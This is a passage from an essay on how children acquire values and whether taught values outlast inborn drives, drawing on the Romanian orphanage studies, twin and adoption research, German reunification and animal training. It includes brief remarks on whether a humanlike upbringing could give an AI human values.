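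Once a child has learned a concept such as honesty, reward can easily attach to it. Words like "good" and "right" already have pleasant associations, and "honest" often appears alongside them. Millidge thinks that feelings spread between concepts that people often mention together, even when the concepts have no logical connection. He thinks this explains how propaganda works and why people who share one political opinion tend to share many unrelated ones. The cortex also sends signals to the brain's reward centers, so an abstract idea can eventually become a reward itself.

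When someone is hungry or in danger, her drives largely determine what she does. At other times, Millidge thinks, she can ask herself what she should do and act on the answer from her world model. This would explain how a book or a conversation can change a person's values without affecting her drives.

On this view, children should be able to say what is right well before they want to do it, and their values should match what the people around them say. Four-year-olds who call stealing wrong but expect the thief to feel good fit the first prediction. The study in which children as a group answered moral dilemmas much as the mothers did, but did not reliably agree with their own mothers, fits the second, presumably because each child hears many people besides her mother.

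The evidence from younger children is less favorable. Toddlers comfort people in distress when they can barely talk, and the three-year-olds in the snail-shell experiment inferred a rule although nobody had used a word like "should." Millidge could say that comforting comes from a drive and that a rule about a shell is hardly a value. Adult homesigners would be a better test. If they keep agreements and feel guilty about cheating as much as their hearing neighbors do, an established language can't be essential to those values. Their difficulty with false beliefs doesn't settle this, because a person can care about fairness and still misjudge what someone else knew.

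### How much has to be inborn

None of these proposals requires a gene for honesty. A comment on *The heritability of human values* estimates that describing the brain's inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. The genome has only about 25,000 genes, and the brain has about 100 trillion connections. But a few thousand lines could include either a lot of specific social circuitry or very little.

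Pope and Turner think that a general learning process and some fairly simple rewards are enough. *The heritability of human values* uses behavior genetics to criticize this view. Political attitudes, for instance, are partly heritable, although nobody is born with a concept of a political party. Defenders of shard theory reply that mathematical skill is heritable too, and evolution can hardly have built in algebra. Genes might affect how parts of the brain learn without specifying what they learn. This reply seems right, but heritability doesn't favor shard theory either. Byrnes also expects genetic differences, because he thinks people are born with drives of different strengths.

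Another of Turner's critics thinks he overstates how hard the problem was for evolution. Animals had circuits for finding food and avoiding danger long before they had a cortex. When the cortex evolved, it learned partly by predicting the bodily states that those circuits control, so its concepts were connected to the circuits from the start. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off a fear response. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the same process works for abstract concepts. It explains the response to an armed stranger well, but is harder to apply to honesty because no particular bodily state goes with it.

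Other researchers, including Sripada and Stich, believe that people have mental machinery specifically for norms. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, in Emotion Researcher, sets out this view. If they are right, the genome would not have to locate the concept of honesty, because any rule the child stored as a norm would come with motivation to follow it. But the machinery would first have to recognize norms, and "norm" is also an abstract concept. It would presumably have to rely on cues that a child can see or hear, such as angry faces, so the proposal is closer to Byrnes's than it first appears.

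Byrnes has also argued that a humanlike childhood would not be enough to give an AI human values, because such a childhood already depends on humanlike drives. Being raised by a loving family would have no effect on a rock, and a program motivated only to play chess would look for a chessboard and spend its childhood playing against itself. Children play together because they want to, and in most cultures adults don't make them do it.

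The person Byrnes was arguing with replied that getting along with others might be useful to a program that learns by prediction, and that language models had acquired many human concepts without bodies. Byrnes answered that the models did so by imitating huge amounts of human writing, which is not how children learn. He added that such a program would say "I'm hungry" when people typically say it, not when it needed anything itself.

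Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulation supports Byrnes on one point, since a learner that didn't value the caregiver's reward would never go to the green square, however long she stayed. But valuing a single number was enough for the learner to start helping another player, so the simulation isn't evidence that the drive has to be as elaborate as the one Byrnes describes.

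## What severe early deprivation changes

Byrnes's argument concerned a learner with no human drives growing up in a loving family. Children in Romania's institutions, by contrast, were born with ordinary drives but had almost nobody to raise them. Two long-running studies, one in Bucharest and one in Britain, followed some of these children after they moved to families.

### What the children lacked

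Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, fell from power in 1989. Under his rule, most children in the country's institutions lived with extremely poor hygiene, too little food and hardly any individual attention, according to *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017).

Even an institution that feeds its children properly usually can't give them a stable caregiver. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* that staff work in rotation, look after many children at once and often leave. A child there has little chance of forming the kind of responsive relationship that predicted a stronger conscience in the Iowa studies.

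A severely deprived child also hears less talk directed at her. *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability* reports that young people who have lived in institutions score well below average at understanding words and sentences, even after they leave. A child who has missed that much conversation has presumably missed many explanations of why she shouldn't push people.

### Slips of paper in a hat

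Comparing children in institutions with children who have left them can be misleading, because families may choose the healthiest children. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, avoided this problem by assigning children to foster care at random. It remains the only randomized trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care, according to a 2023 synthesis of its results, *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project*.

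The researchers screened 187 children aged 6 to 31 months in six institutions. They excluded 51 who had serious medical conditions, such as genetic syndromes or signs of fetal alcohol syndrome. They assigned the other 136 to two groups at random by drawing identifying codes from a hat. Half went to foster families, at an average age of about 22 months, and half continued with usual care, which at first meant staying in the institution. The researchers also recruited a comparison group of local children who had never lived in an institution.

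Bucharest had hardly any foster care at the time, so the team found and trained 56 families. Social workers supported the families and encouraged them to commit emotionally to the child as well as meet practical needs. The Romanian authorities made all later decisions about where the children lived, and the researchers kept no child in an institution just for the study. By age 18, all but 13 of the children in usual care had moved to families.

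The researchers still compared the children by the groups they were first randomly assigned to, because regrouping them later would have reintroduced selection bias. The trial therefore mostly compares an early move to a well-supported family with a later move to an ordinary one, and probably understates the harm of spending a whole childhood in an institution.

### Callousness at age 12

In *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015) measured callous-unemotional traits, such as feeling little guilt or empathy, when the children were nearly 13. They had data for 95 children from the trial and 50 who had never lived in an institution. The children who had spent their early years in institutions had more of these traits than those who had not. Among boys in the trial, those randomly assigned to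 foster care had fewer of these traits than those assigned to usual care.

The researchers had also observed the children with their caregivers at three and a half. Among boys, caregivers' responsiveness to distress helped explain why foster care reduced callousness, but their warmth did not. An adult can be affectionate during play yet fail to comfort a child who gets hurt. Wright, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Maternal sensitivity to distress, attachment and the development of callous‐unemotional traits*, suggest that children who receive sensitive responses to their own distress may become better at responding to distress in others.

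The result is less certain than it looks. Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023), in *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, note that the foster care and usual care groups did not differ significantly in their average scores when boys and girls were analyzed together. A difference appeared only when the researchers counted children who scored above a cutoff. Children in usual care were 7.2 times more likely to exceed it. The cutoff described in the review is two standard deviations above the sample's average. Only about 2 percent of people score that high on a bell curve, so the figure of 7.2 probably depends on a few children.

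The researchers also didn't randomly assign how caregivers responded to distress. A boy who comes to an adult when he is hurt is easier to comfort than one who hides, so the boys' behavior may have affected how caregivers responded. The children's caregivers filled in the questionnaires, and foster parents may describe a child more favorably than institution staff do. The trial gives reasonable evidence that early foster care makes some boys less callous, but only weak evidence about which part of the care is responsible.

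It is also unclear whether callous children lack a response to other people's suffering or suppress it. Pasalich and colleagues describe two routes to these traits. Some children seem to inherit weak emotional reactions, while others react strongly at first and learn to suppress their feelings after abuse or neglect. In one study they review, adolescents in foster care with more callous-unemotional traits were also more anxious, depressed and lonely, which would be surprising if they felt very little. If many of the Bucharest boys took the second route, their drive to respond to distress may have survived the institution but had little effect on their behavior.

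### Foster care's effects up to adulthood

The 2023 synthesis combined 7,088 scores from 130 of the children between the ages of two and a half and 18. Overall, children who had drawn foster care scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on intelligence, growth and brain activity taken together, and 0.25 lower on psychiatric symptoms. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.26 puts the average child from the foster care group ahead of about 60 of every 100 children in the usual care group. The effects on separate outcomes varied a good deal:

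| Outcome | Foster care minus usual care, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| IQ | +0.39 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Physical growth | +0.28 | 0.07 to 0.48 |
| Brain activity (relative alpha power) | +0.06 | −0.16 to 0.29 |
| Reactive attachment disorder symptoms | −0.61 | −0.81 to −0.39 |
| Disinhibited social engagement symptoms | −0.35 | −0.56 to −0.15 |
| Anxiety, depression and similar problems | −0.22 | −0.42 to −0.03 |
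| Aggression and other conduct problems | −0.15 | −0.32 to 0.05 |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder symptoms | −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.15 |

Children with *reactive attachment disorder* don't go to a caregiver for comfort or respond when they get it. Those with *disinhibited social engagement disorder* approach strangers as readily as people they know. Foster care had its largest effect on reactive attachment disorder, which makes sense because the program aimed to improve relationships. It made almost no difference to conduct problems in early childhood, but by adolescence the foster care group had noticeably fewer.

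The latest follow-up, led by Megan Hare and reported by Hedrih in July 2026, tested 93 of the original 136 children at an average age of nearly 19. It measured skills needed to live independently, such as self-care and communication. On average, the usual care group performed like people aged 12.5 and the foster care group like people aged 15.2. Both groups were well behind the young people who had never lived in an institution.

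Better caregiving at ages 12 and 16 helped explain the advantage of the foster care group. However, staff who knew the families rated the caregiving, and they may have thought better of parents whose children were doing well. These skills also do not amount to a conscience, since someone can be good at conversation and housekeeping without caring much about other people.

### Adopted into Britain

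After Ceaușescu's fall, British families adopted hundreds of Romanian children. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 of them, who had spent up to 43 months in institutions, and compared them with 52 children adopted within the United Kingdom. The study was not an experiment, but the Romanian children moved abruptly from some of the worst institutions in Europe to stable and mostly well-off homes.

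Sonuga-Barke and colleagues divided the Romanian children into those who had spent less than six months in an institution, including 21 who had come straight from their own homes, and those who had spent longer. On most measures, the first group did about as well as the British adoptees at every age. The second group had higher rates of autism symptoms, inattention and overactivity, and disinhibited social engagement, and these differences lasted into their twenties. As young adults, 36 percent of the second group were unemployed, compared with 10 percent of the first and 14 percent of the British adoptees. Risk jumped among children who had spent between 6 and 12 months in an institution, rather than rising steadily with each month of deprivation.

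Researchers measured indiscriminate friendliness by asking parents whether their child was too friendly with strangers, intruded on them or seemed unaware of social boundaries. In *Adult disinhibited social engagement in adoptees exposed to extreme institutional deprivation*, Kennedy, Kreppner and colleagues (2017) found that such behavior was six times as common in young adults who had spent more than six months in institutions. But this behavior on its own wasn't linked to wider mental health problems or difficulties in daily life.

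These young adults clearly want contact with people, but they don't seem to make the usual distinction in how they treat strangers and people close to them. That could matter for learning values if Byrnes is right that children give more weight to approval from people who matter to them. The evidence linking overfriendliness to callousness is mixed. Pasalich and colleagues describe a clinical study of 20 children in which all 15 who had both attachment disorders showed callous-unemotional traits, but none of the five who were only disinhibited did. But among the adult adoptees who had spent more than six months in institutions, those who were still overfriendly had more of these traits than those who weren't.

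At age 15, the adoptees' callous-unemotional traits weren't significantly associated with how long they had spent in an institution. This counts against the idea that more deprivation makes a child more callous, and it fits poorly with the Bucharest result. Each child's experiences in the institution may matter more than the length of the stay, but the institutions' records could hardly show what those experiences were.

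About a fifth of the adoptees who had more than six months of deprivation and took part as adults (15 people) had none of the measured problems at any assessment. Nobody has established what protected them.

### Judging right from wrong after abuse

Children who are abused or neglected at home still have families, but the adults who should be teaching them not to hurt people are hurting or ignoring them. If moral judgment depended on good care, these children's moral judgment should be impaired.

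The psychologist Judith Smetana has tested this more than once. In 1984, she and her colleagues gave abused and neglected preschoolers the moral/conventional task, which asks whether an act would still be wrong with permission or in another place. Even Kelly and Stich, who criticize the task, count that study among those that found the usual pattern.

Smetana, Daddis and colleagues later interviewed 17 physically abused children, 19 neglected children and 19 similar children with no history of either for *Effects of Provocation on Maltreated and Nonmaltreated Preschoolers' Understanding of Moral Transgressions* (1999). Each child judged six offenses, once when the victim had done nothing and once when the victim had provoked the offender. All three groups thought unprovoked offenses were more serious and deserved more punishment than provoked ones. The groups didn't differ in how severely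 they judged the offenses, but they did differ in the emotions they associated with them.

A study this small can easily miss a difference. Comparing 36 maltreated children with 19 others gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. The 1999 results are therefore much stronger evidence against a severe impairment of moral judgment than against a modest one.

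Maltreated children may not act on their moral judgments. Hoffman-Plotkin and Twentyman (1988), in *Multimodal Assessment of Behavioral and Cognitive Deficits in Abused and Neglected Preschoolers*, observed three groups of 14 children in their classrooms. The abused children were the most aggressive, and the neglected children interacted least with others. Many abused preschoolers may therefore know that hitting is wrong and hit anyway, though we can't be sure because the evidence comes from two studies of different children.

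One explanation comes from Turiel's account, in which a child learns that hitting is wrong by connecting a victim's pain with her own. An abused child already knows from experience that being hit hurts, but she may still need a kind parent to learn to care when someone else is hit.

Children who experienced severe early deprivation seem to have more difficulty with moral judgments that require more than recognizing harm. The institutionalized adolescents who judged accidental harm harshly had trouble working out what other people knew. *Reactive Attachment Disorder and Cognitive, Affective and Behavioral Dimensions of Moral Development* compared 20 adopted or fostered children who had the disorder, 18 who didn't and 35 typical children. Those with the disorder were more concerned about punishment than the typical children, and they suggested less realistic ways of putting things right. Perhaps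 they were less motivated by morality or had more reason to expect punishment.

The evidence makes it likely that a child can judge plain cases of harm normally while her concern for other people is impaired. But the preschoolers who judged hitting normally and the 12-year-olds with callous traits were different children with different histories. A better test would be to give the moral/conventional task to children from the institutions and measure their callousness at the same time.

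### Is there a sensitive period?

A *sensitive period* is a stage of development in which an experience, or the lack of it, has an unusually strong and lasting effect. The jump in risk among the Romanian adoptees who spent more than six months in an institution looks like evidence of one. Perhaps babies need a particular person to respond to them in the second half of their first year, and can't fully make up for it later if they don't have one.

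Nearly all these children entered an institution soon after birth. One who left at 20 months had also spent about 20 months there, so the study can't separate the effect of age from that of length of stay. King's College London's *Deprivation in early childhood can affect mental health in adulthood* reports that the study could not determine whether there is such a window. To find out, researchers would need to compare these children with others who entered at, say, two and stayed just as long.

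In the Bucharest trial's foster care group, children who entered foster care at a younger age did better at first, but the advantage shrank as they grew up. The association between age at placement and a combined measure of intelligence, growth and brain activity was 0.23 at 42 months, 0.18 at eight years and only 0.09 at 16, when it could easily have been due to chance. Staying with the same family became more important. In adolescence, those still with their original foster family scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on this measure than those who had moved.

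All the children in the foster group had moved into foster care by the age of 33 months, so the trial can't show what would have happened if they had waited until they were five. Foster care helped the group even though every child was more than six months old at the move, so if there is a sensitive period for social development, it doesn't end abruptly at six months.

Later help may also aid recovery. Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, found that about half of the Romanian adoptees had received psychological therapy or special support at school by age 11. Between 11 and their early twenties, those who had received more help improved more in autism symptoms, attention, overfriendliness and IQ.

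However, children with more severe symptoms were more likely to get help, and people with extreme scores tend to score closer to average the next time, with or without help. The data show a sign of this, since children with worse experiences of family and peers also seemed to improve more until the researchers controlled for other factors. But this tendency is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the link between help and improvement still appeared when the researchers separately analyzed the children with more autism symptoms.

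General developmental delay can't account for the lasting social problems, although it may have made learning about people harder in the early years. Among adoptees with more than six months of deprivation, the share with an IQ below 80 started out very high and fell to a normal level by young adulthood, but overfriendliness persisted. Maughan, in *Long-term sequelae of early deprivation*, suggests that adoptive homes may be better at repairing cognitive problems.

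Malnutrition is harder to rule out. The adoptees had been hungry as well as neglected, and in Bucharest foster care improved growth, so better food may have contributed to the other benefits. But Bucharest children who moved into foster care earlier had higher IQs without being significantly larger than those who moved later, and foster care affected attachment more than growth. Poor food alone seems unlikely to make a child stop seeking comfort, but hunger may still have had some lasting effect on the brain in the British adoptees.

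Two findings weaken the case for selection, the possibility that parents gave up babies because of a disability and that the least healthy then stayed longest. *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation* reports that the adoptees entered institutions at an average age of about ten days, which is too early for most disabilities to be obvious. *Do natural experiments have an important future* adds that almost no child left before the government fell, so how long children stayed depended largely on when they were born.

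Some differences between the children with longer and shorter stays may remain. A third of those with longer stays had weighed less than 2,500 grams at birth, compared with 22 percent of those with shorter stays, though this could be chance. The researchers also couldn't control for whether a mother had smoked or abused drugs during pregnancy. In Bucharest, every child had the same chance of being drawn for a foster family, which protects the main comparison from all these problems.

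### When everything is missing at once

Suppose a boy from one of the institutions breaks another child's toy and shows no guilt. He may have trouble imagining what the other child wanted, because he has so rarely talked with anyone about people's thoughts. He may never have had a caregiver whose disappointment mattered to him. Or nobody may have told him that he shouldn't break other children's things. An institution can deprive a child of concepts, care and teaching at the same time, and a foster family then supplies all three together.

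The Bucharest trial shows that foster placement as a whole matters, but it can't separate the effects of its parts. The finding about distress compares warmth with responsiveness, two aspects of care, but doesn't compare care with teaching. Neither study tests whether values last longer when a child learns them before or after the concepts they depend on, because the institutions delayed both the values and the concepts.

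Studying deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign comes closer to testing the effect of care separately, since many of these children have parents who comfort them but little access to conversation. If they show ordinary guilt and concern for others, then care can probably lead a child to be concerned about other people without much talk. But a family can also teach without much language, for example by taking a toy out of a child's hand and giving it back to its owner, so this comparison wouldn't completely separate the effect of care from that of teaching.

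## Whether taught values hold better than inborn drives

Although the Romanian studies couldn't test it, there is a simple argument that values last longer when children learn them after the concepts they depend on. It implies that such values should hold even better than hunger or fear:

1. The values that adults teach rely on rich concepts, such as ownership, while drives respond to simple triggers, such as a cry.
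2. A motive that relies on richer concepts carries over to more situations.
3. A motive that carries over to more situations holds better.

If all three statements are true, values that children learn once they have the concepts hold better than inborn drives. The conclusion doesn't follow without the last statement, which is easy to leave out because it sounds obvious.

A value *holds* if it passes five tests. Suppose the girl with the red truck has learned that things should be returned to their owners.

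- **No supervision:** She returns a friend's truck even if nobody will ever know she had it.
- **Temptation:** She returns it even though she badly wants to keep it.
- **New situations:** She also returns things nobody has taught her about, such as money that a shop pays her by mistake.
- **Time:** She still returns things when she is 40.
- **Contrary teaching:** She goes on doing so after people she respects tell her that finders are keepers.

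Researchers can apply the same five tests to drives. Nobody seems to have compared a value and a drive on all five, so the evidence comes from separate lines of research.

### Nobody in the room

A drive doesn't depend on supervision. A hungry child wants a cookie as much when she is alone in the kitchen as when her mother is there. A taught value can therefore be as independent of supervision as a drive, but hardly more so.

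Many taught values hold less well. In the Iowa studies, willingness to follow a mother's rules only moderately predicted good behavior when the child was alone. Kristin Leimgruber and her colleagues reported in 2012 that five-year-olds were generous mainly when the child they were giving to could see what they were doing.

### Four scented stickers

Children can also state a value and then give in to temptation in front of an adult. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won’t*, tested 102 children aged three to eight at the Boston Museum of Science. Each child got four scented stickers in her favorite color. Some of the children could put any number of them in an envelope for another child who would visit later. Others only said how many they *should* give. In a second study, 59 more children predicted how many they *would* give. The averages were:

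| Age | Should give | Would give | Gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 5–6 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| 7–8 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.71 |

At every age, children thought they should give about half, but the youngest gave an eighth. Only the seven- and eight-year-olds came close to an equal split, and about a quarter of them still gave less than they thought another child should.

The younger children applied the rule to themselves as well as to others. The three- and four-year-olds also expected others to share, guessing that another child had given nearly three of the four stickers. Children of the same age predicted that they would favor themselves, so the younger children don't seem to have planned to share equally and then failed to follow through. Children who did better on a test of self-control, which involved saying "night" when they saw a picture of the sun, shared more,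 but only because they were older.

Smith and colleagues conclude that children know the norm by age three and give it more weight as they get older. When children explained what they had just done, the share of classifiable answers that mentioned fairness or kindness rose from 20 percent among the youngest to 81 percent among the oldest. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a child who has just kept all four stickers can hardly say she did it to be fair. The groups were also small. Only 11 of the youngest children had real stickers to share, and different children answered each question.

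*Priming Behavioral Control Enhances Sharing in Preschoolers* instead attributes the gap to weak behavioral control. It reports that preschoolers shared more after researchers primed them to think about controlling their behavior. *Shared Developmental Trajectories for Fractional Reasoning and Fine Motor Ability* describes another proposal, that young children lack the number skills to divide things fairly. This can't explain much of the gap in Smith and colleagues' study, which used four stickers so that even the youngest children could recognize an equal split.

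The result counts against the argument under any of these explanations. Children aren't born wanting scented stickers, but the urge to keep things appears in infancy, and for about four years the children followed it over a rule they understood and accepted. Similarly, four-year-olds may call stealing wrong but expect the thief to feel good.

### Starving for a cause

Adults can resist much stronger temptations. Few drives are stronger than hunger, but in 1981 Irish republican prisoners in the Maze prison in Northern Ireland refused food in a campaign for political status. They could have ended their hunger at any meal, yet ten of them starved to death, including Bobby Sands, who lasted 66 days.

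Religious fasting is milder than a hunger strike but far more common. During Ramadan, hundreds of millions of Muslims go without food and water from dawn to sunset for about a month. Most of them are ordinary people, so their fasting is better evidence that a value can overrule a drive in an ordinary person. But each fast lasts only hours, and the people around them are usually fasting too.

Psychologists have also studied *sacred values*, which people refuse to trade for money or other material benefits. In 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and their colleagues published surveys of Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something many of them considered sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Adding money to a deal made those who held these values angrier and more supportive of violence. They objected less when the other side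 also gave up something it held sacred.

The surveys measured what people said about imaginary deals, but Gregory Berns and his colleagues (2012) offered people up to $100 in real money to sign a statement that contradicted one of their beliefs. People sold some beliefs but refused to sell others at any price. However, $100 is not a great temptation, and signing a statement isn't the same as acting against a value.

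These cases show that a value can override a drive, but not how often it does. Historians remember the prisoners who died, but nobody keeps a similar record of people who planned to fast and then ate. The organizers had also chosen the strikers from a larger group of volunteers. Thirteen other men joined the strike and survived, some because their families agreed to medical treatment. Researchers studied the settlers and refugees because their conflict had resisted every attempt at compromise.

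### Cases that nobody taught

The argument that taught values hold better than inborn drives is strongest for new situations. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* defines values as broad goals that apply across situations, a common definition in psychology. Someone who values honesty can work out that it applies to a tax return, even with no distressed victim present to trigger an inborn drive.

But a definition can't show that people act on a value everywhere it applies. Lepper's second graders, who had obeyed a mild threat not to play with a toy, cheated less at an unrelated game three weeks later. In the Iowa studies, however, toddlers' willingness to leave toys alone barely predicted their willingness to tidy up. People with rich concepts also have more ways to decide that a value doesn't apply, as many of the 14-year-olds in Nucci and Turiel's interviews did when asked about the stranger's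 $10 bill.

Inborn drives also carry over to new situations, but only to those that resemble their triggers. The taste for sweetness evolved long before candy existed, but it still makes people like candy, and an actor's sobs can upset an audience.

### From adolescence to middle age

Hunger and fear last a lifetime, so a value can last as long as they do but no longer. Psychologists usually measure how stable values are by asking people about them twice and checking whether those who scored higher than others the first time still do.

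*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* followed Germans whose average age was about 28 in 1999 and who answered the same questions roughly every three and a half years. For openness to change, the correlation from one survey to the next was between .54 and .67. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .6 means that about 70% of people in the top half stay there. Conservation, which covers values such as tradition and security, started out more stable and became less so.

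Adult values are fairly stable, but they do change. Using 11 years of Dutch data, *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* found that people who joined the survey before their fifties shifted toward values that focus on others, and that values seemed to settle after that.

Values and personality traits also differ in stability. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* reports that people's most important values change much less than their less important ones, while personality traits are about equally stable whether they are strong or weak, and slightly less so when they are very strong. The average stability of all a person's values therefore understates how well the ones she cares about most will last.

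Koenig, McGue and Iacono (2008), in *Stability and Change in Religiousness During Emerging Adulthood*, studied female twins in Minnesota, one group at 14 and 18 and another at 20 and 25. Overall religiousness, which covered things like attendance at religious services, prayer and the importance of religion in daily life, fell in the younger group but not in the older one. Between 14 and 18, 45 percent of the girls began going to services less often and 10 percent more often.

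Longer gaps weaken the link further. In an earlier study that Koenig and colleagues cite, church attendance at about 16 correlated only .2 to .3 with attendance at about 27. With a correlation of .3, about 60 of every 100 teenagers in the top half for attendance would still be in the top half 11 years later, compared with 50 by chance.

### Twins, adoptees and the home they left

A value that lasts may not have lasted because somebody taught it. Parents who take their daughter to church also pass on their genes. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people, so researchers can estimate how much of the difference between people goes with genes and how much with the home that twins share. In the simplest version,

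genes = 2 × (identical twins' correlation − fraternal twins' correlation)

shared home = identical twins' correlation − genes

At 18, the correlations for religiousness were .78 for identical twins and .69 for fraternal twins. Genes then account for 2 × (.78 − .69) = .18, or 18 percent of the differences, and the shared home for 60 percent. The full model that Koenig and colleagues used gives similar figures for that age:

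| Age | Genes | Shared home | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2% | 74% | 24% |
| 18 | 21% | 55% | 24% |
| 20 | 27% | 49% | 24% |
| 25 | 46% | 30% | 24% |

At age 14, the home explained nearly all of the similarity between twins. By age 25, its share had fallen by more than half, and it may have fallen further. The simple formula estimates the home's share at age 25 to be only 3 percent, while the full model, which also uses the women's scores at age 20, estimates it to be between 9 and 49 percent.

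Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, found a similar pattern for politics. The influence of the shared home grew between ages 9 and 17, with no sign of genetic influence. In the early twenties, a sizable genetic influence appeared among those who had left their parents' home, and it stayed about the same through adulthood.

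One interpretation is that parents' teaching wears off once children can do as they like. Children may never have internalized some of it, since a 14-year-old often goes to church because her parents take her. If that is her only reason, she stops going as soon as she moves out.

Genetic influence may rise because genes affect which friends and ideas a person seeks out once she can choose them, so the rise doesn't mean that a drive has taken over. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, note that twin studies have found that values and personality share genetic influences, which would fit this explanation.

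The influence of the home does not always fade. *Familial Resemblance in Religiousness in a Secular Society* found a large influence of the shared environment on most measures of religiousness in 2,237 Danish twins born between 1970 and 1989, though fewer than half of the twins who received the survey answered it. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, found no fading in 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 and 27, though they had expected it. Genetic influence on authoritarianism, a preference for obedience and convention, was no greater in the older groups, and the environment that only the twins shared mattered more in adulthood than at 15.

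That last result is not good evidence for parental teaching. Petrova (2026), in *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently than dominance preferences*, reports that the researchers suspect political discussions with peers and between the twins explain it. The study measured authoritarianism with only four questions, and compared different people at each age rather than following the same people over time.

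Adoption gives a cleaner test, because adoptive parents pass on no genes to the child. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* examined 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. For most of the seven attitudes it measured, parents had influenced their children both through genes and in other ways. Upbringing by parents had the most influence on general political orientation and egalitarianism, while genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism. In Sweden, *It Runs in the Family* (Oskarsson, Dawes and Lindgren, 2017) found that adoptees were more likely to run for office if their adoptive parents had, and that this effect was about as large as that of having biological parents who had run. This result shows that an adoptive home can influence adult behavior, though running for office is not itself a value.

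All of these methods explain *differences* between people, so they can miss the effect of teaching that everyone receives equally. If every family in Minnesota taught its children equally well not to steal, differences between homes would explain none of the variation in honesty, even if the teaching were the only reason anyone was honest. Researchers need to compare societies to see the effect of something a whole society teaches.

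### Forty-five years apart

The division of Germany was close to a natural experiment. From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under a communist government that redistributed a great deal of wealth, while West Germans lived in a market economy. Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that after reunification East Germans favored redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after accounting for their economic interests. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. Because the two groups were growing more alike, the researchers estimated that the difference would disappear in one to two generations.

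Later data suggest that it may take longer. In the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey, East Germans in 1997 were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to say that the state should provide financial security for groups such as the old, the sick and the unemployed. The gap narrowed quickly until 2002 and then much more slowly. In 2017, 48 percent of East Germans and 35 percent of West Germans thought the state should be responsible for families' financial security. Most of the narrowing after 2002 came from younger people replacing older ones rather than from individuals changing their minds.

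After 1990, East Germans lived among institutions that rewarded different views, a form of contrary teaching, yet many kept their old views for 27 years and some passed them on to their children. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with a parent from the East were more likely to want the state to support families and old people, whether or not they were born in the East themselves. The difference on the other three questions was too small to be reliable.

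It is less clear that anyone *taught* East Germans these views. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* quotes Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln as saying that the effect could come from indoctrination in schools or from getting used to a large public sector. East and West may also have differed before the country split, and people who disliked communism were probably more likely to leave, though neither explains very well why the effect is larger in people who lived under communism longer. The German case is good evidence that a society can give people lasting values, but it doesn't compare the strength of those values with that of an inborn drive.

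### Pigs that wouldn't bank their coins

Drives can survive contrary teaching too. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland and Breland (1961) describe failures in their business of training animals for shows and advertisements. They taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank for food. At first a pig carried the coins eagerly, but over weeks or months it began dropping each one, pushing it along the ground with its snout and tossing it in the air. Eventually it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and didn't earn enough food to get through the day. Making the pigs hungrier made the behavior worse.

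A raccoon that had learned to put coins in a box started rubbing them together instead, as if it were washing food. It did this more and more, even though it got no reward. Breland and Breland called the pattern *instinctive drift* because the animals drifted from what they had learned toward their species' natural way of getting food.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) interpreted the pig's behavior as a kind of learning. The coin had come to signal food, so the pig started treating it as food. If they are right, the drive overrode the training partly because it had become attached to a new object, much as happens when a child acquires a value.

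The pigs are limited evidence for two reasons. First, they are selected cases, as the hunger strikers are, because the Brelands had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly with success, and wrote about the failures. Second, the pigs had no value to lose. They carried coins for food, so they resemble a child who tidies up for candy more than one who thinks she ought to.

Extinguished fears are another common example of a drive prevailing over later training. Rats that have learned to expect a shock after a tone freeze when they hear it, but they stop if the tone then sounds many times without a shock. The psychologist Mark Bouton and others found that when rats learn this second lesson in a different cage, the fear comes back as soon as they return to the first one. It can also come back just because time has passed. The rats seem to have kept the old lesson and added a new one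 that applies mainly where they learned it.

A rat's reaction to pain is inborn, but its fear of a tone is learned. So when the fear returns, an earlier lesson is overriding a later one, which is some evidence against the idea that later teaching carries over more widely. However, a rat learning that a tone is harmless is very different from a child learning about fairness, and the later lesson in these experiments didn't use richer concepts than the earlier one.

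### Do values borrow their strength?

Taught values may override an inborn drive only by triggering another one, such as shame or the wish for approval. A boy may share his stickers because he would be ashamed to keep them, and a hunger striker may refuse food because of what his comrades would say if he ate. If taught values always work this way, the conflict is between two drives, and it makes no sense to ask whether values are stronger than drives.

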